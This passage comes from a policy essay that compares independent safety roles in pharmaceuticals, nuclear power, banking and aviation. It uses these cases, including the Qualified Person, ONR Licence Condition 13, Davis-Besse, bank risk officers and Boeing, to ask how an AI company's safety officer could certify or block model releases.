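FDA inspectors often find that quality units are not working as the law requires. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported an FDA official as saying that the most common problem in drug inspection reports in fiscal year 2024 was failure to follow the written procedures required by section 211.22(d). Inspectors cited it 184 times. FDA carried out 989 drug quality inspections that year, according to the FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time*, or roughly five for every such citation. GMP Insiders' *FY 2025 FDA Inspection Observations* also puts section 211.22(d) first in its list of frequent citations.

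Those numbers probably make the industry look worse than it is, since FDA more often inspects factories it considers risky. Many of the citations also concern paperwork, and the counts don't show how many bad batches reached patients. Warning letters, which FDA sends about more serious violations, are more worrying. BioProcess Online (2025) counted 54 citations in that year's letters up to early December for quality units with inadequate authority or poorly defined responsibilities. Another 26 concerned inadequate laboratory testing before release.

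Almost half a century after the US rule took effect, inspections show that some companies still have a quality unit that cannot do the main job the rule gave it. FDAnews published a case in which someone outside the quality unit had approved the manufacturing and testing records for a batch of lidocaine cream and released it. The company's written procedure did not include the quality unit's power to reject a batch. According to RegDataLab, inspectors at a site in Medley, Florida, found in July 2025 that the quality unit lacked the authority to review records and investigate errors. FDA left the company to correct the problem voluntarily.

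In May 2013 the US subsidiary of Ranbaxy, an Indian manufacturer of generic drugs, pleaded guilty to felony charges and agreed to pay $500 million in criminal and civil penalties. Ranbaxy had misreported stability tests, which measure whether a medicine stays within its limits as it ages. It ran some of them weeks or months after the dates it gave the FDA, and others within a few days of each other when they should have been months apart. Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive, had reported the company to the authorities.

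As with the steel tests at Bradken, an independent approver who trusted the file would have approved the product. The EU is partly protected because importers must normally retest each batch that arrives from outside the Union. Retesting should catch tablets that are already too weak, but it cannot catch false stability data, because no test on arrival can establish what a tablet will contain in eighteen months. For that, the Qualified Person depends on the manufacturer's figures and on audits of the factory.

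### The EU's 2026 reform

The European Parliament approved a large reform of EU medicines law on 25 November 2026, according to ABC Color's *El PE aprueba hasta doce años de exclusividad de las patentes* (2026). The reform does not change the Qualified Person's power over batches. Bird & Bird's *EU Pharma Package* (2026) explains that member states have two years from the new directive's entry into force to change their national laws. The current rules should therefore apply until about the start of 2029.

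The February 2026 compromise text from the Council of the EU makes the role somewhat stricter. The Qualified Person must live and work in the EU and have experience suited to the products they certify. If a member state suspends them, the suspension covers every manufacturing licence concerned, so they cannot continue in the role for another of those manufacturers.

The largest change concerns medicines that companies finish at many small sites, for example close to the patient. A Qualified Person at a central site will have to supervise and visit these sites, and the company must provide resources in proportion to the number of sites. If a problem at one of them affects quality or safety, both the Qualified Person and the company that holds the marketing authorisation must tell the regulators without undue delay. An AI law could usefully include a similar duty, because the safety officer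 would then have to report such problems to the regulator with or without the employer's permission.

### Whether a new AI model could have a Qualified Person

A Qualified Person's power to refuse a batch can be absolute because a regulator has already made the hardest judgement, weighing the drug's benefits against its harms and approving the limits when no particular shipment was waiting. A new frontier model is more like a new drug than a new batch, and its developer has usually set the capability thresholds in its own safety framework. If a safety officer can only enforce those limits, the company can get around the officer by rewriting them.

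Tests of AI models are also harder to repeat. Two good laboratories that measure the same tablets should get nearly the same result. But a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack depends on how skilfully the testers prompt it, which tools they give it and how long they keep trying, so two competent teams may disagree. A laboratory also measures the dose directly, while a model's score on a set of biology problems is only indirect evidence of how much it would help someone make a weapon. One advantage of software is that the cryptographic check Gomez and colleagues propose can cover every copy of a model, whereas a laboratory tests a few tablets and infers the quality of the rest.

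AI safety officers have no legally defined training like the Qualified Person's. Lawmakers could create it, as Europe did for medicines in 1975, when it let people already doing the work continue without the new qualifications. The difficulty would be deciding what to teach, because methods of testing frontier models can be out of date within a year. Chemists had reliable ways of measuring the contents of a tablet long before the law required a Qualified Person to check them.

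When a Qualified Person or quality unit refuses a batch, the manufacturer usually loses some materials and production time, but its other batches stay on sale. An AI safety officer who refuses a frontier model may hold up the company's most important product while competitors launch theirs, and so would face far more pressure. The loss is often smaller than it first appears, since the company can finish a test or add a safeguard and try again, and customers can keep using the previous model. Releasing a bad model can do more lasting damage than releasing a bad batch, because a manufacturer can recall tablets by their batch number but an AI company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

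An absolute refusal could still work for part of the deployment decision. A certifying officer could check that staff had completed every required test, that the results were within the agreed limits, that the safeguards were switched on, and that the company was about to release the version its staff had tested. In the earlier example of a company that wants to launch before its network-attack test is finished, the officer would have to refuse the certificate because the test has no result, and the launch would wait twelve days. For this to work, the company must not be able to drop the test from the list a week before launch, so changes to the list would need approval from an outside body, as changes to a medicine's specification do. The certificate would not settle whether the tests and limits were good enough, just as the Qualified Person does not decide this for medicines. The outside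 body, or someone else with the authority to judge residual risk, would have to make that decision.

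## Nuclear safety committees and independent quality assurance

British nuclear operators may reject their safety committee's advice, but they must first tell the regulator and explain why. The committee cannot block a decision the way a Qualified Person can block a batch of medicine. Its influence comes largely from the regulator, which learns of the disagreement and can intervene. American law relies more on protecting quality assurance staff inside the company. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, a badly corroded reactor kept running into 2002. Neither the plant's quality assurance staff nor the regulator, which had already drafted a shutdown order, stopped it.

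### Britain's Licence Condition 13

Anyone who runs a nuclear site in Britain needs a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Every licence carries the same 36 standard conditions, which ONR says cover a site from design to decommissioning. Condition 13 requires the operator to set up a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, including at least one who is independent of its operations. Five members, one of them independent, must attend each meeting. The operator sends ONR every member's qualifications and experience, and any member ONR objects to must leave. ONR also approves the committee's terms of reference, so the operator cannot narrow them without ONR's agreement.

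ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide*, reissued in March 2026, sets a strict test of independence. A member who benefits from the operator beyond committee fees is not independent, which excludes employees, directors, consultants and contractors. Retired staff may serve, but not as the only independent member. Rosenbacke and colleagues' question about who pays the supervisor's pension applies to this exception, because the operator may be paying the retired member's. The minimum of one independent member in seven is also low, though ONR's inspectors look for a better balance.

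Suppose engineers want to change a reactor's cooling system. The operator keeps a schedule of matters that must go to the committee, and ONR expects the schedule to include safety cases and the plant changes that matter most for safety. The engineers write a paper, and members question them about it at a formal meeting. The chair then sums up the advice and records any differences of professional opinion. The committee may advise managers to reject the paper as inadequate. The chair takes the advice to the board or senior managers, who decide what to do and report back. ONR must receive a full record of the meeting within 14 days.

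ONR wants the committee to advise senior management, not to approve its decisions. It believes a duty to agree or endorse could undermine the committee's advisory role. Because executive decisions remain with senior management, managers cannot claim that the committee made them. The proposed AI rule differs in that it would let a safety officer refuse sign-off.

An operator may use ONR-approved arrangements to seek advice outside a formal meeting when a safety problem is urgent. It may not do so for commercial convenience, so a competitor's launch date would not be a valid reason.

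### What happens when an operator rejects advice

An operator that plans to reject any of the committee's advice, "in whole or in part", must promptly tell ONR and explain why. ONR should therefore often hear before the work starts, but the condition does not require the operator to wait for a response. The operator must also record its reasons in the minutes of the meeting where it made the decision, and share them with the committee's chair.

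Condition 13 gives ONR no power to enforce the committee's advice, so ONR has to use its other powers. Its *Licence condition handbook* (2017) lists several, including directions, which are orders, and consents, without which an operator may not take a specified step. To obtain a consent, the operator must satisfy ONR that the step is safe. ONR can also direct an operator to shut down a plant. A manager who rejects the committee's advice therefore has to expect questions from a regulator that gains nothing if the work goes ahead and may be able to stop it. A formal risk acceptance that stays in the company's own files does not create this pressure.

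If the condition applied to the AI company that wants to launch before its network-attack test is finished, the chief executive would have to send the regulator the safety officer's objection and the reasons for rejecting it. The regulator would then have less than a week to read them and decide whether to intervene. Nuclear projects usually move more slowly, so an AI law might need to add a short waiting period.

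Nobody seems to have published a count of how often British operators reject their committees' advice, or a collection of inspection findings on the committees' independence. ONR should be able to produce the count, because it receives the notices and the minutes and expects each operator to summarise the committee's advice and the operator's response in an annual review. Inspectors may also sit in on meetings, and they check how often internal members send deputies. But ONR warns that an operator can have adequate arrangements under Condition 13 without an effective committee.

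A low count of rejections would be hard to interpret anyway, because an operator can avoid them by settling disagreements before the committee meets. Engineers can sound out the sceptical members and adjust the paper until nobody objects. The committee can also soften its wording. ONR counts something as advice only if ignoring it could seriously affect nuclear safety or breach a licence condition. Anything milder is a point for consideration, which the operator may reject without notifying ONR. A chair who wants to stay on good terms with management has a reason to choose the milder label.

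Settling matters privately can make a plant safer, as when engineers add a safeguard because they expect the committee to ask for it. Managers then have nothing to reject. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who would rather count changed decisions than refusals, would call that a success. But ONR also receives no notice when the committee members gave way. The condition limits this problem a little. The committee may give advice only at a properly constituted meeting, and the minutes sent to ONR must cover everything discussed there, including the milder points, but not earlier drafts or conversations. An AI law could close part of this gap by requiring the company to keep the first version of each proposal that its safety officer saw.

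### Quality staff under American law

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) main rule on quality assurance staff, who check, audit and inspect work that affects safety, is in Appendix B to part 50 of its regulations. The rule, as quoted in training slides from the NRC (2009), requires these staff to have enough authority and freedom to identify problems, recommend solutions and verify that the solutions have been carried out. They must also report to a level of management high enough to give them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule" when these conflict with safety. Federal regulations contain a nearly identical rule for the storage of spent fuel (eCFR).

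The independence clause protects the people who find a problem, but it does not cover what happens when managers listen to them and carry on anyway. It has no equivalent of the British duty to tell the regulator. Quality staff who are free of schedule pressure may still be overruled by a manager who is under it.

The NRC (2026) proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing on 1 July 2026, following an executive order by President Trump. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let applicants that meet certain conditions choose a new Appendix T instead of Appendix B. Independent assessors would still need authority, technical knowledge and freedom from their own management. Companies could match the amount of checking to the importance of each part, and in some cases the NRC would stop overseeing their suppliers. The falsified steel tests at Bradken are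 a reason for caution about ending that oversight.

### The delayed inspection at Davis-Besse

The utility FirstEnergy owned the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. The plant's reactor sat in a thick steel vessel full of hot, pressurised water containing boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, passed through the vessel's lid, or reactor head. In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks around several nozzles. A nozzle with such a crack can break off and let the cooling water escape. In August the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March 2002.

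GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, describes how the NRC handled this request. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably had them too. In September, NRC staff concluded that a delay would fail to meet four of the agency's five safety principles. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down, but it believed it needed direct proof of a leak to enforce its ban on such leaks, and it could get that proof only by shutting down the reactor. The burden of proof therefore fell on those who wanted to shut the reactor down, as it had on the engineers before the Challenger launch.

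At the end of November, the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to its commissioners and asked whether the company could do anything to make the order unnecessary. The next day, FirstEnergy offered to lower the reactor's temperature by 7 °F, name an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle broke, and shut down by 16 February. The NRC accepted within several days. One NRC official regarded the measures as "window dressing". NRC staff thought that only the dedicated operator would reduce the risk significantly, and they learned after approving the delay that this person would have other duties.

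The NRC also relied on a risk estimate. It put the chance that a cracked nozzle would cause a serious loss of cooling water at about 1 in 50 a year, and the chance that such a loss would damage the reactor core at about 1 in 370. Together these give a chance of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 a year, or roughly a seventh of that over the seven extra weeks. The estimated risk was above the level the NRC generally accepts. GAO's consultants found that the estimate was also too low and that the NRC had not analysed its uncertainty. The calculation concerned nozzles that might break, but the worst damage was in the reactor head itself.

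In early March 2002, during the inspection, workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the head and found a pineapple-sized hole. Acid leaking from a cracked nozzle had corroded through about six inches of carbon steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the pressurised water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

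### Why the company's reviewers did not stop the reactor

FirstEnergy had quality staff and a nuclear review board, yet the corrosion went undetected for at least four years. NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the event was preventable and that the plant had failed to ensure safety issues got proper attention. FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary, FENOC, blamed management oversight, its system for correcting known problems, a lack of technical rigour and poor compliance with its own programmes in its presentation *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002). GAO noted that the company did not correctly identify the source of the acid deposits while the corrosion was probably spreading.

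These accounts describe a failure to understand the evidence more than a dispute that the reviewers lost. Independence from the schedule is of little use to reviewers who do not see that they have a reason to object. The NRC's own inspectors also knew of acid deposits on the head and of air monitors clogged with acid, but did not realise how serious these signs could be. The NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer and therefore inspected it less. The leak was also tiny, about a fortieth of the unidentified leakage that the plant's operating limits allowed.

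FENOC's *Root Cause Analysis Report* on the later investigation lists a team of company employees and outside technical experts. Two people assessed management's decisions, one from an industry body and the other from the company's nuclear review board. The board member was badly placed to judge whether the board should have stepped in earlier.

### Penalties and the restart

The reactor stayed shut for two years, and by March 2004 the shutdown and repairs had cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, nearly twenty times the penalties that followed. The NRC fined the company $5.45 million in 2005. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution, and admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC while arguing for the delay.

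Before allowing a restart, the NRC wanted evidence that the organisation had changed as well as the equipment. FirstEnergy rated its own safety culture on many separate points and at first averaged the scores. NRC inspectors (2004) pointed out that averaging could hide a serious problem among minor ones, and the company replaced the averages with a judgement on each point. An AI company that combines its safety test results into a single score could make the same mistake. A survey in November 2003 found that some important departments had become more negative since March. The NRC reviewed 20 assessments by outside organisations and was not satisfied that FirstEnergy had fixed its organisational problems until 2009.

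### The regulator's decision

Condition 13 is meant to bring disputes to an outside authority with the power to act. The dispute over Davis-Besse reached one, the NRC, but the reactor still ran for almost seven weeks past the NRC's deadline, partly because the NRC relied on what the company told it, and some of that was false. A British committee with outside members might have questioned the company's claims before they reached the regulator, but only if those members had looked beyond the papers management gave them.

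The NRC also kept a poor record of its decision. GAO found no minutes of the meeting at which the agency agreed to the delay, and FirstEnergy received a written explanation only a year later. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC denied this, and its files could not settle the matter. A regulator that receives notice of an AI company's override should have to record its reasons for allowing the launch, as the company must record its reasons for wanting it.

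GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, including how to weigh risk estimates against other safety considerations. The NRC replied that its existing guidance was sufficient. An AI regulator would need to decide in advance how much evidence it requires to stop a release, because the company will usually hold most of that evidence and the two sides may have only days to argue about it.

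## Chief risk officers and risk committees in banks

Banks offer better evidence than a single case such as Davis-Besse of how much difference an independent reviewer usually makes. Hundreds of banks run similar businesses, some appointed senior risk staff years before others, and their share prices give a rough daily measure of how risky they are. The chief risk officer is the executive who measures and challenges risk across the whole bank. Banks with powerful risk officers did better in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. But when the law later made other banks create risk committees and appoint risk officers, researchers could not detect any fall in risk.

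### US rules since the Dodd-Frank Act

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010 in response to the crisis. It required publicly traded bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. The Federal Reserve's Regulation YY, which implements this part of the act, also required those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) lists the main conditions: the committee must deal only with risk, have an independent director as its chair, meet at least quarterly and include someone with experience managing risk, and the officer must report directly to both the committee and the chief executive.

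Congress raised the threshold for risk committees to $50 billion in May 2018, and the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for chief risk officers to $100 billion in 2019.

Regulation YY has the chief risk officer report directly to directors but does not give the officer power to refuse a loan or a trade. Many banks' own policies require a credit officer to approve large loans, but the main statistical studies do not isolate the effect of that power. These studies therefore provide evidence about board-level authority but little about sign-off.

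A second set of US rules protects risk officers better. In 2014 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, adopted "heightened standards" for those with at least $50 billion in assets. The standards require the board or its risk committee to approve the appointment, pay and removal of the bank's chief risk executive. EU law similarly prevents a bank from removing its head of risk without the approval of the board in its supervisory role.

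In December 2025, the OCC (2025) proposed raising the threshold for the American safeguard from $50 billion to $700 billion in assets. This would reduce the number of covered banks from 38 to 8, according to KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026). Many of the other 30 would still need a chief risk officer under Regulation YY, but that rule does not require the board to approve the officer's dismissal.

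### Banks that chose to have strong risk officers

The best-known evidence in favour of risk officers is Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012). They scored the risk functions of 72 large US bank holding companies for every year from 1994 to 2009. These companies held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. Four of the six items in the score concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance and whether the committee met more often than average.

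The study's main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5 per cent of trading days, or about 12 days a year. The average was 4.7 per cent. When a bank's score rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between banks, its tail risk was about 13 per cent lower the next year. For an average bank, that would be a drop from 4.7 to about 4.1 per cent. The reduction was only about 5 per cent in a version of the analysis that compared different banks instead of following each bank over time.

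Banks with stronger risk functions before the crisis also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during it. They seemed to own fewer of the mortgage securities that set off the crisis, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli controlled more flexibly for bank size.

The score measures much more than whether a bank had a risk officer. By 2008 all 72 banks had one, broadly defined, but even in 2009 fewer than half had a risk officer among their five best-paid people. When Ellul and Yerramilli replaced the combined score with separate measures of the officer's relative pay and the board's oversight, and followed each bank over time, neither measure was significantly linked to tail risk. Their data therefore support a strong risk function as a whole but don't show which part of it a law should require.

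*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared the share returns of US banks from July 2007 to December 2008. Whether the chief risk officer sat on the bank's executive board made no significant difference, but whom the officer reported to apparently made a very large one. Compared with shareholders in similar banks where the officer reported to neither the board nor the chief executive, shareholders finished with about 24 cents more per dollar invested at the start if the officer reported to the board, and about 28 cents less if the officer reported to the chief executive.

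Supporters of board-level authority should not rely heavily on those figures. The full sample had 372 banks, but Aebi and colleagues knew the reporting lines of only 85 of the larger ones. The chief risk officer reported to the board at seven of those banks and to the chief executive at six. With so few banks, one or two unusual ones could produce much of the difference, and the main calculation also controlled for 14 other characteristics. The study did not test the dual reporting line that US law now requires.

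They found that having a risk committee was associated with worse returns, but each meeting it held during the year was associated with better ones. On their main estimates, a committee had to meet six or seven times a year to offset the worse returns associated with having one, and the average was about four. This is probably because some banks set up committees that did very little, not because committees themselves do harm.

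Aebi and colleagues also found that banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis, and on some measures did worse. They suggest that boards had pushed managers to take risks that shareholders wanted at the time. If so, the usefulness of an officer who reports to the board depends on how willing the board is to give up profit. Directors of AI companies may face similar pressure from investors.

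### A possible harm from appointing a risk officer

The sociologists Dobbin, Kim Pernell and Jiwook Jung reached a less favourable conclusion in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), a study of the 157 largest US banks between 1995 and 2010. Banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of the riskiest derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets), but not more of the safer, traditional kinds. The paper offers two explanations. Risk officers had come to see their job as getting the best return for a given amount of risk, which made complex derivatives attractive. Traders may also have policed themselves less because someone senior was now in charge of risk.

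Pernell told the University of Toronto that risk managers had lost influence in the booming 1990s and responded by promoting themselves as a source of profit. An AI safety officer could make the same shift if the company values the officer mainly for getting models approved quickly. Admiral Bowman objected to safety specialists at Naval Reactors because of a concern similar to the one about traders.

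Banks may have hired risk officers because of their derivatives business, which would also explain the derivatives finding. A bank that plans to expand in derivatives has good reason to hire a risk officer first, and Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives businesses had stronger risk functions. Holding more derivatives also does not always put a bank in more danger, since it may use some of them to offset other risks.

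### Banks that the law forced to change

The Dodd-Frank Act let researchers avoid part of this problem, because it forced some banks to create committees and appoint officers they had not chosen to have. Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared the change in risk at large banks that had no risk committee when the act passed with the change at large banks that already had one. Both groups faced the act's other new rules, so those rules should have affected them about equally.

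In the 2019 version of the study, risk fell in both groups after the act, but no further at the banks that the law forced to change. Banks made to appoint a chief risk officer even seemed to become riskier, by about 23 per cent of the typical level. That result came from only four banks and disappeared when the sample excluded the crisis years of 2008 and 2009. The comparison for committees was larger but still small, with 14 banks forced to add a committee and 38 that already had one.

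The authors also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it, which should be much alike except for the legal requirement. They again found no significant effect of a risk committee. Too few banks were close to the $50 billion threshold to allow the same comparison for risk officers.

They later extended the data to 2018 and ran 120 versions of the analysis, using five measures of risk. They reported in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) that the new roles were associated with significantly lower risk in 3 per cent of the versions, significantly higher risk in 14 per cent, and no significant effect in the remaining 83 per cent. Running more versions does not add more banks, so the study could still have missed a modest benefit. But if the mandate had made banks much safer, significantly lower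 risk should have appeared in more than about four of the 120 versions.

### Why the studies disagree

Cautious directors might limit a bank's mortgage lending and also hire a powerful risk officer. The bank would then do well in a crash even if the officer never changed a decision, and a researcher who looked only at the officer and the share price would wrongly credit the officer. Ellul and Yerramilli tried several ways of ruling this out, for example by predicting each bank's score from changes at other banks of similar size after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. They concluded that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not explain the whole link, but accepted that such changes probably explain some of it.

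A study of the mandate might also miss a real benefit. *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023), from Drexel University's LeBow College of Business, points out that the banks that stood to gain most from a risk committee may already have had one by 2010. In that case, the law would mainly have affected the banks that needed a committee least, along with some whose managers did not want to be watched and could comply without giving the committee much influence.

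Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, found evidence for this account. Before the act, large, complex banks with thin capital cushions were most likely to have risk committees. A small bank that mostly makes ordinary loans can follow its risks through its accounts, which the audit committee already checks. Banks that the law forced to add a committee did not become less risky. Those that had set one up voluntarily had lower tail risk, although their share prices moved more from day to day. They did better still when committee members had expertise in risk.

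Stulz and colleagues also interviewed the chairs of 14 risk committees. The chairs said their committees questioned managers rather than just approving their proposals, though chairs have a reason to describe their own committees favorably. They also said that tasks required by regulators took up much of the time they would otherwise have spent on monitoring. An AI law that gave a safety committee a long list of reports to review could have the same effect.

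Another difficulty is that banks earn money by taking risks. A bank that improves its controls may sensibly lend more because it trusts them, so its total risk stays the same. An AI company with a good safety officer could likewise release more capable models. Share prices also measure losses to shareholders, so they would not reflect most of the harm if an AI model helped someone attack a hospital. Even a perfect study of bank shares would therefore not show how well a safety officer protects the public.

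Some evidence suggests that the wider effort to control risk after the crisis did help. American Banker's *Risk management labor costs weigh on stress-tested banks* describes a study of risk management hiring at large banks subject to the Federal Reserve's stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession. A co-author of the study said that this hiring was reducing banks' risk, but at a cost to profits. The stress tests may deserve much of the credit, because a bank with poor results can face limits on payouts to shareholders, while a risk officer's warning has no such automatic consequence.

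### HBOS, Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank

Bank failures help explain why having a risk officer is not enough. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) noted that JPMorgan Chase had both a chief risk officer and a board risk committee when its London office lost about $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in 2012. JPMorgan could absorb the loss, but HBOS, Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank eventually needed rescue or closed, and the risk function failed differently at each.

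Paul Moore, head of regulatory risk at the large British bank HBOS, warned its directors that the bank was growing too fast and its sales culture was out of control. James Crosby, the chief executive, dismissed Moore in late 2004, and a sales executive with no background in risk management replaced him. HBOS nearly collapsed in 2008, and taxpayers put in about £20 billion. Crosby had by then become deputy chairman of the Financial Services Authority, Britain's financial regulator. He resigned from that post in February 2009, a day after Moore's account became public.

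Moore only partly predicted the crash, though he is often credited with doing so. He worried mostly about how HBOS sold products to ordinary customers, whereas its largest losses came from lending to businesses, especially in property. HBOS asked the accounting firm KPMG, which was also its auditor, to investigate his complaints. KPMG did not uphold them, and the regulator accepted that conclusion. In 2013, a parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that HBOS's risk function had low status and that its successive heads lacked experience in risk and looked elsewhere in the bank for their next promotion. Protection against dismissal might have kept Moore in the job, but it would not have given the risk function enough standing to stop the property lending.

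Credit Suisse staff measured the danger from Archegos correctly but failed to act on it. The bank had lent heavily to Archegos, an investment firm that had borrowed to make very large bets on a few shares. When those shares fell in March 2021, Archegos could not pay, and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion. The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for the bank's board and found that staff on both the business and risk sides had let Archegos exceed its risk limits for long periods, at times more than tenfold, though it found no fraud.

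A Credit Suisse oversight committee discussed Archegos in September 2020, and staff later proposed terms that would have made the firm put up more collateral, but Archegos kept postponing the conversation. In mid-March 2021, with the new terms still not agreed, Credit Suisse paid $2.4 billion back to Archegos because the firm's bets had risen in value. The most senior executives learned how serious the exposure was only in the days before the default. Nobody had refused the business, so nobody had to decide whether to overrule a refusal. A limit that automatically stopped new lending until a named person accepted the excess risk would at least have forced a decision. The chief risk officer left in April 2021, and UBS took over Credit Suisse in an emergency rescue two years later.

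Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months, from April 2022 until a new one started in January 2023, ten weeks before the bank failed. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

The bank bought most of the bonds in 2020 and 2021, when it had a chief risk officer, so the later vacancy does not explain those purchases. It also had a board risk committee, which met 18 times in 2022. According to the Federal Reserve's review, the bank had repeatedly exceeded its limits on interest-rate risk since 2017. In 2022 managers changed an assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits in the bank. The bank's risk model then showed less risk, although the bank still held the same bonds. An AI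 company could do something similar by altering a dangerous-capability test until its AI model passes.

The Federal Reserve's supervisors found serious weaknesses in the bank's governance in 2022 but, by the agency's own account, did not push the bank hard enough to fix them. The vacancy left nobody at senior level whose main job was to object while interest rates were rising. A law that requires a safety officer therefore needs a deadline for replacing one who leaves and a rule on who can approve releases in the meantime.

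### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

Regulators fined Peter Cummings, the head of corporate lending at HBOS, £500,000 in 2012, and for years he was the only executive they had penalised over the bank's failure. It was hard to take action against others because responsibility for the main decisions was spread across committees. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers most British financial firms.

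Anyone who takes a senior role at a bank, including chief executive, chief risk officer or chair of the risk committee, first needs a regulator's approval. The bank must submit a statement of that person's responsibilities and keep a map of how responsibilities fit together across the firm. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager responsible for that area, provided they can prove the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

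A senior manager, unlike someone who signs a formal risk acceptance, is answerable for everything in their area, whether or not they signed anything. At Credit Suisse, nobody made a clear decision, so a signature rule would have produced no signature, but a statement of responsibilities would still have identified whose job it was to act. An AI company could combine the two approaches by making one executive permanently responsible for the safety of releases and requiring a separate signed record for each override.

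Penalties have been rare. In the first prominent case, in 2018, regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £640,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. He kept his job. The case is relevant to AI safety staff, who may need to raise concerns about their own chief executive.

A case at the bank TSB more closely resembles the release of an AI model. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, and up to 1.9 million people lost access to online banking. Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready to run the platform. Some of these assurances only described what the supplier's subcontractors expected to finish by the launch. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of banks, fined Abarca £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps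 to make sure TSB supervised the supplier properly. TSB itself paid £48.65 million in fines.

Abarca's penalty came five years after the failed launch and was small compared with the damage, but it sets a useful standard. An executive who vouches that a system is ready must find out what other people's assurances are based on before repeating them. Such a duty might have led someone at the Bradken foundry to retest the steel.

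There is little evidence on whether the regime has made banks safer. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation, about 95 per cent of surveyed firms said the regime had improved individual behaviour, but they were answering their own regulator, and their opinions about behaviour do not measure risk. The small number of penalties is also hard to interpret. Managers may be taking more care because they know they could be held responsible, or regulators may find the cases too difficult to prove. Lawyers and bankers often describe managers who now keep detailed records of the steps they took, perhaps mainly for their own defence.

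In July 2025 the Treasury proposed halving the regime's administrative burden, partly by requiring advance approval for fewer roles and by removing from legislation a separate scheme under which firms certify less senior staff. At the same time, regulators proposed relaxing the rule that lets a person without approval cover a senior role for up to 12 weeks. A firm would only have to submit its application within that time, and the stand-in could continue until the regulators reached a decision. Even under the looser rule, a British bank would find it hard to leave its top risk job empty for eight months, as Silicon Valley Bank did.

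## Boeing's board and its safety officer

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing's board then created a permanent safety committee, and in 2021 the company appointed a chief aerospace safety officer. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of another new 737 in flight. Boeing is a single case, unlike the studies of bank risk committees, but investigators have looked closely at both its boardroom and its factory, so it helps show where such reforms stopped having an effect.

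### Employees who certify aircraft for the regulator

Airlines may not fly a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that its design meets the safety rules. Congress has let aviation regulators delegate some of this work since the 1920s, and a 2005 rule expanded the FAA's power to delegate it to a whole company. Boeing received this delegated authority in 2009. By 2024 more than 1,000 of its employees were approving designs, witnessing tests and inspecting parts on the FAA's behalf.

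In the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, an expert panel that Congress ordered after the crashes explains that an employee doing delegated work is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. Boeing still sets that employee's pay. A Qualified Person in a medicines factory is in a similar position, but many of Boeing's delegated employees judge new designs, which leave more room for argument than a tablet's specification does.

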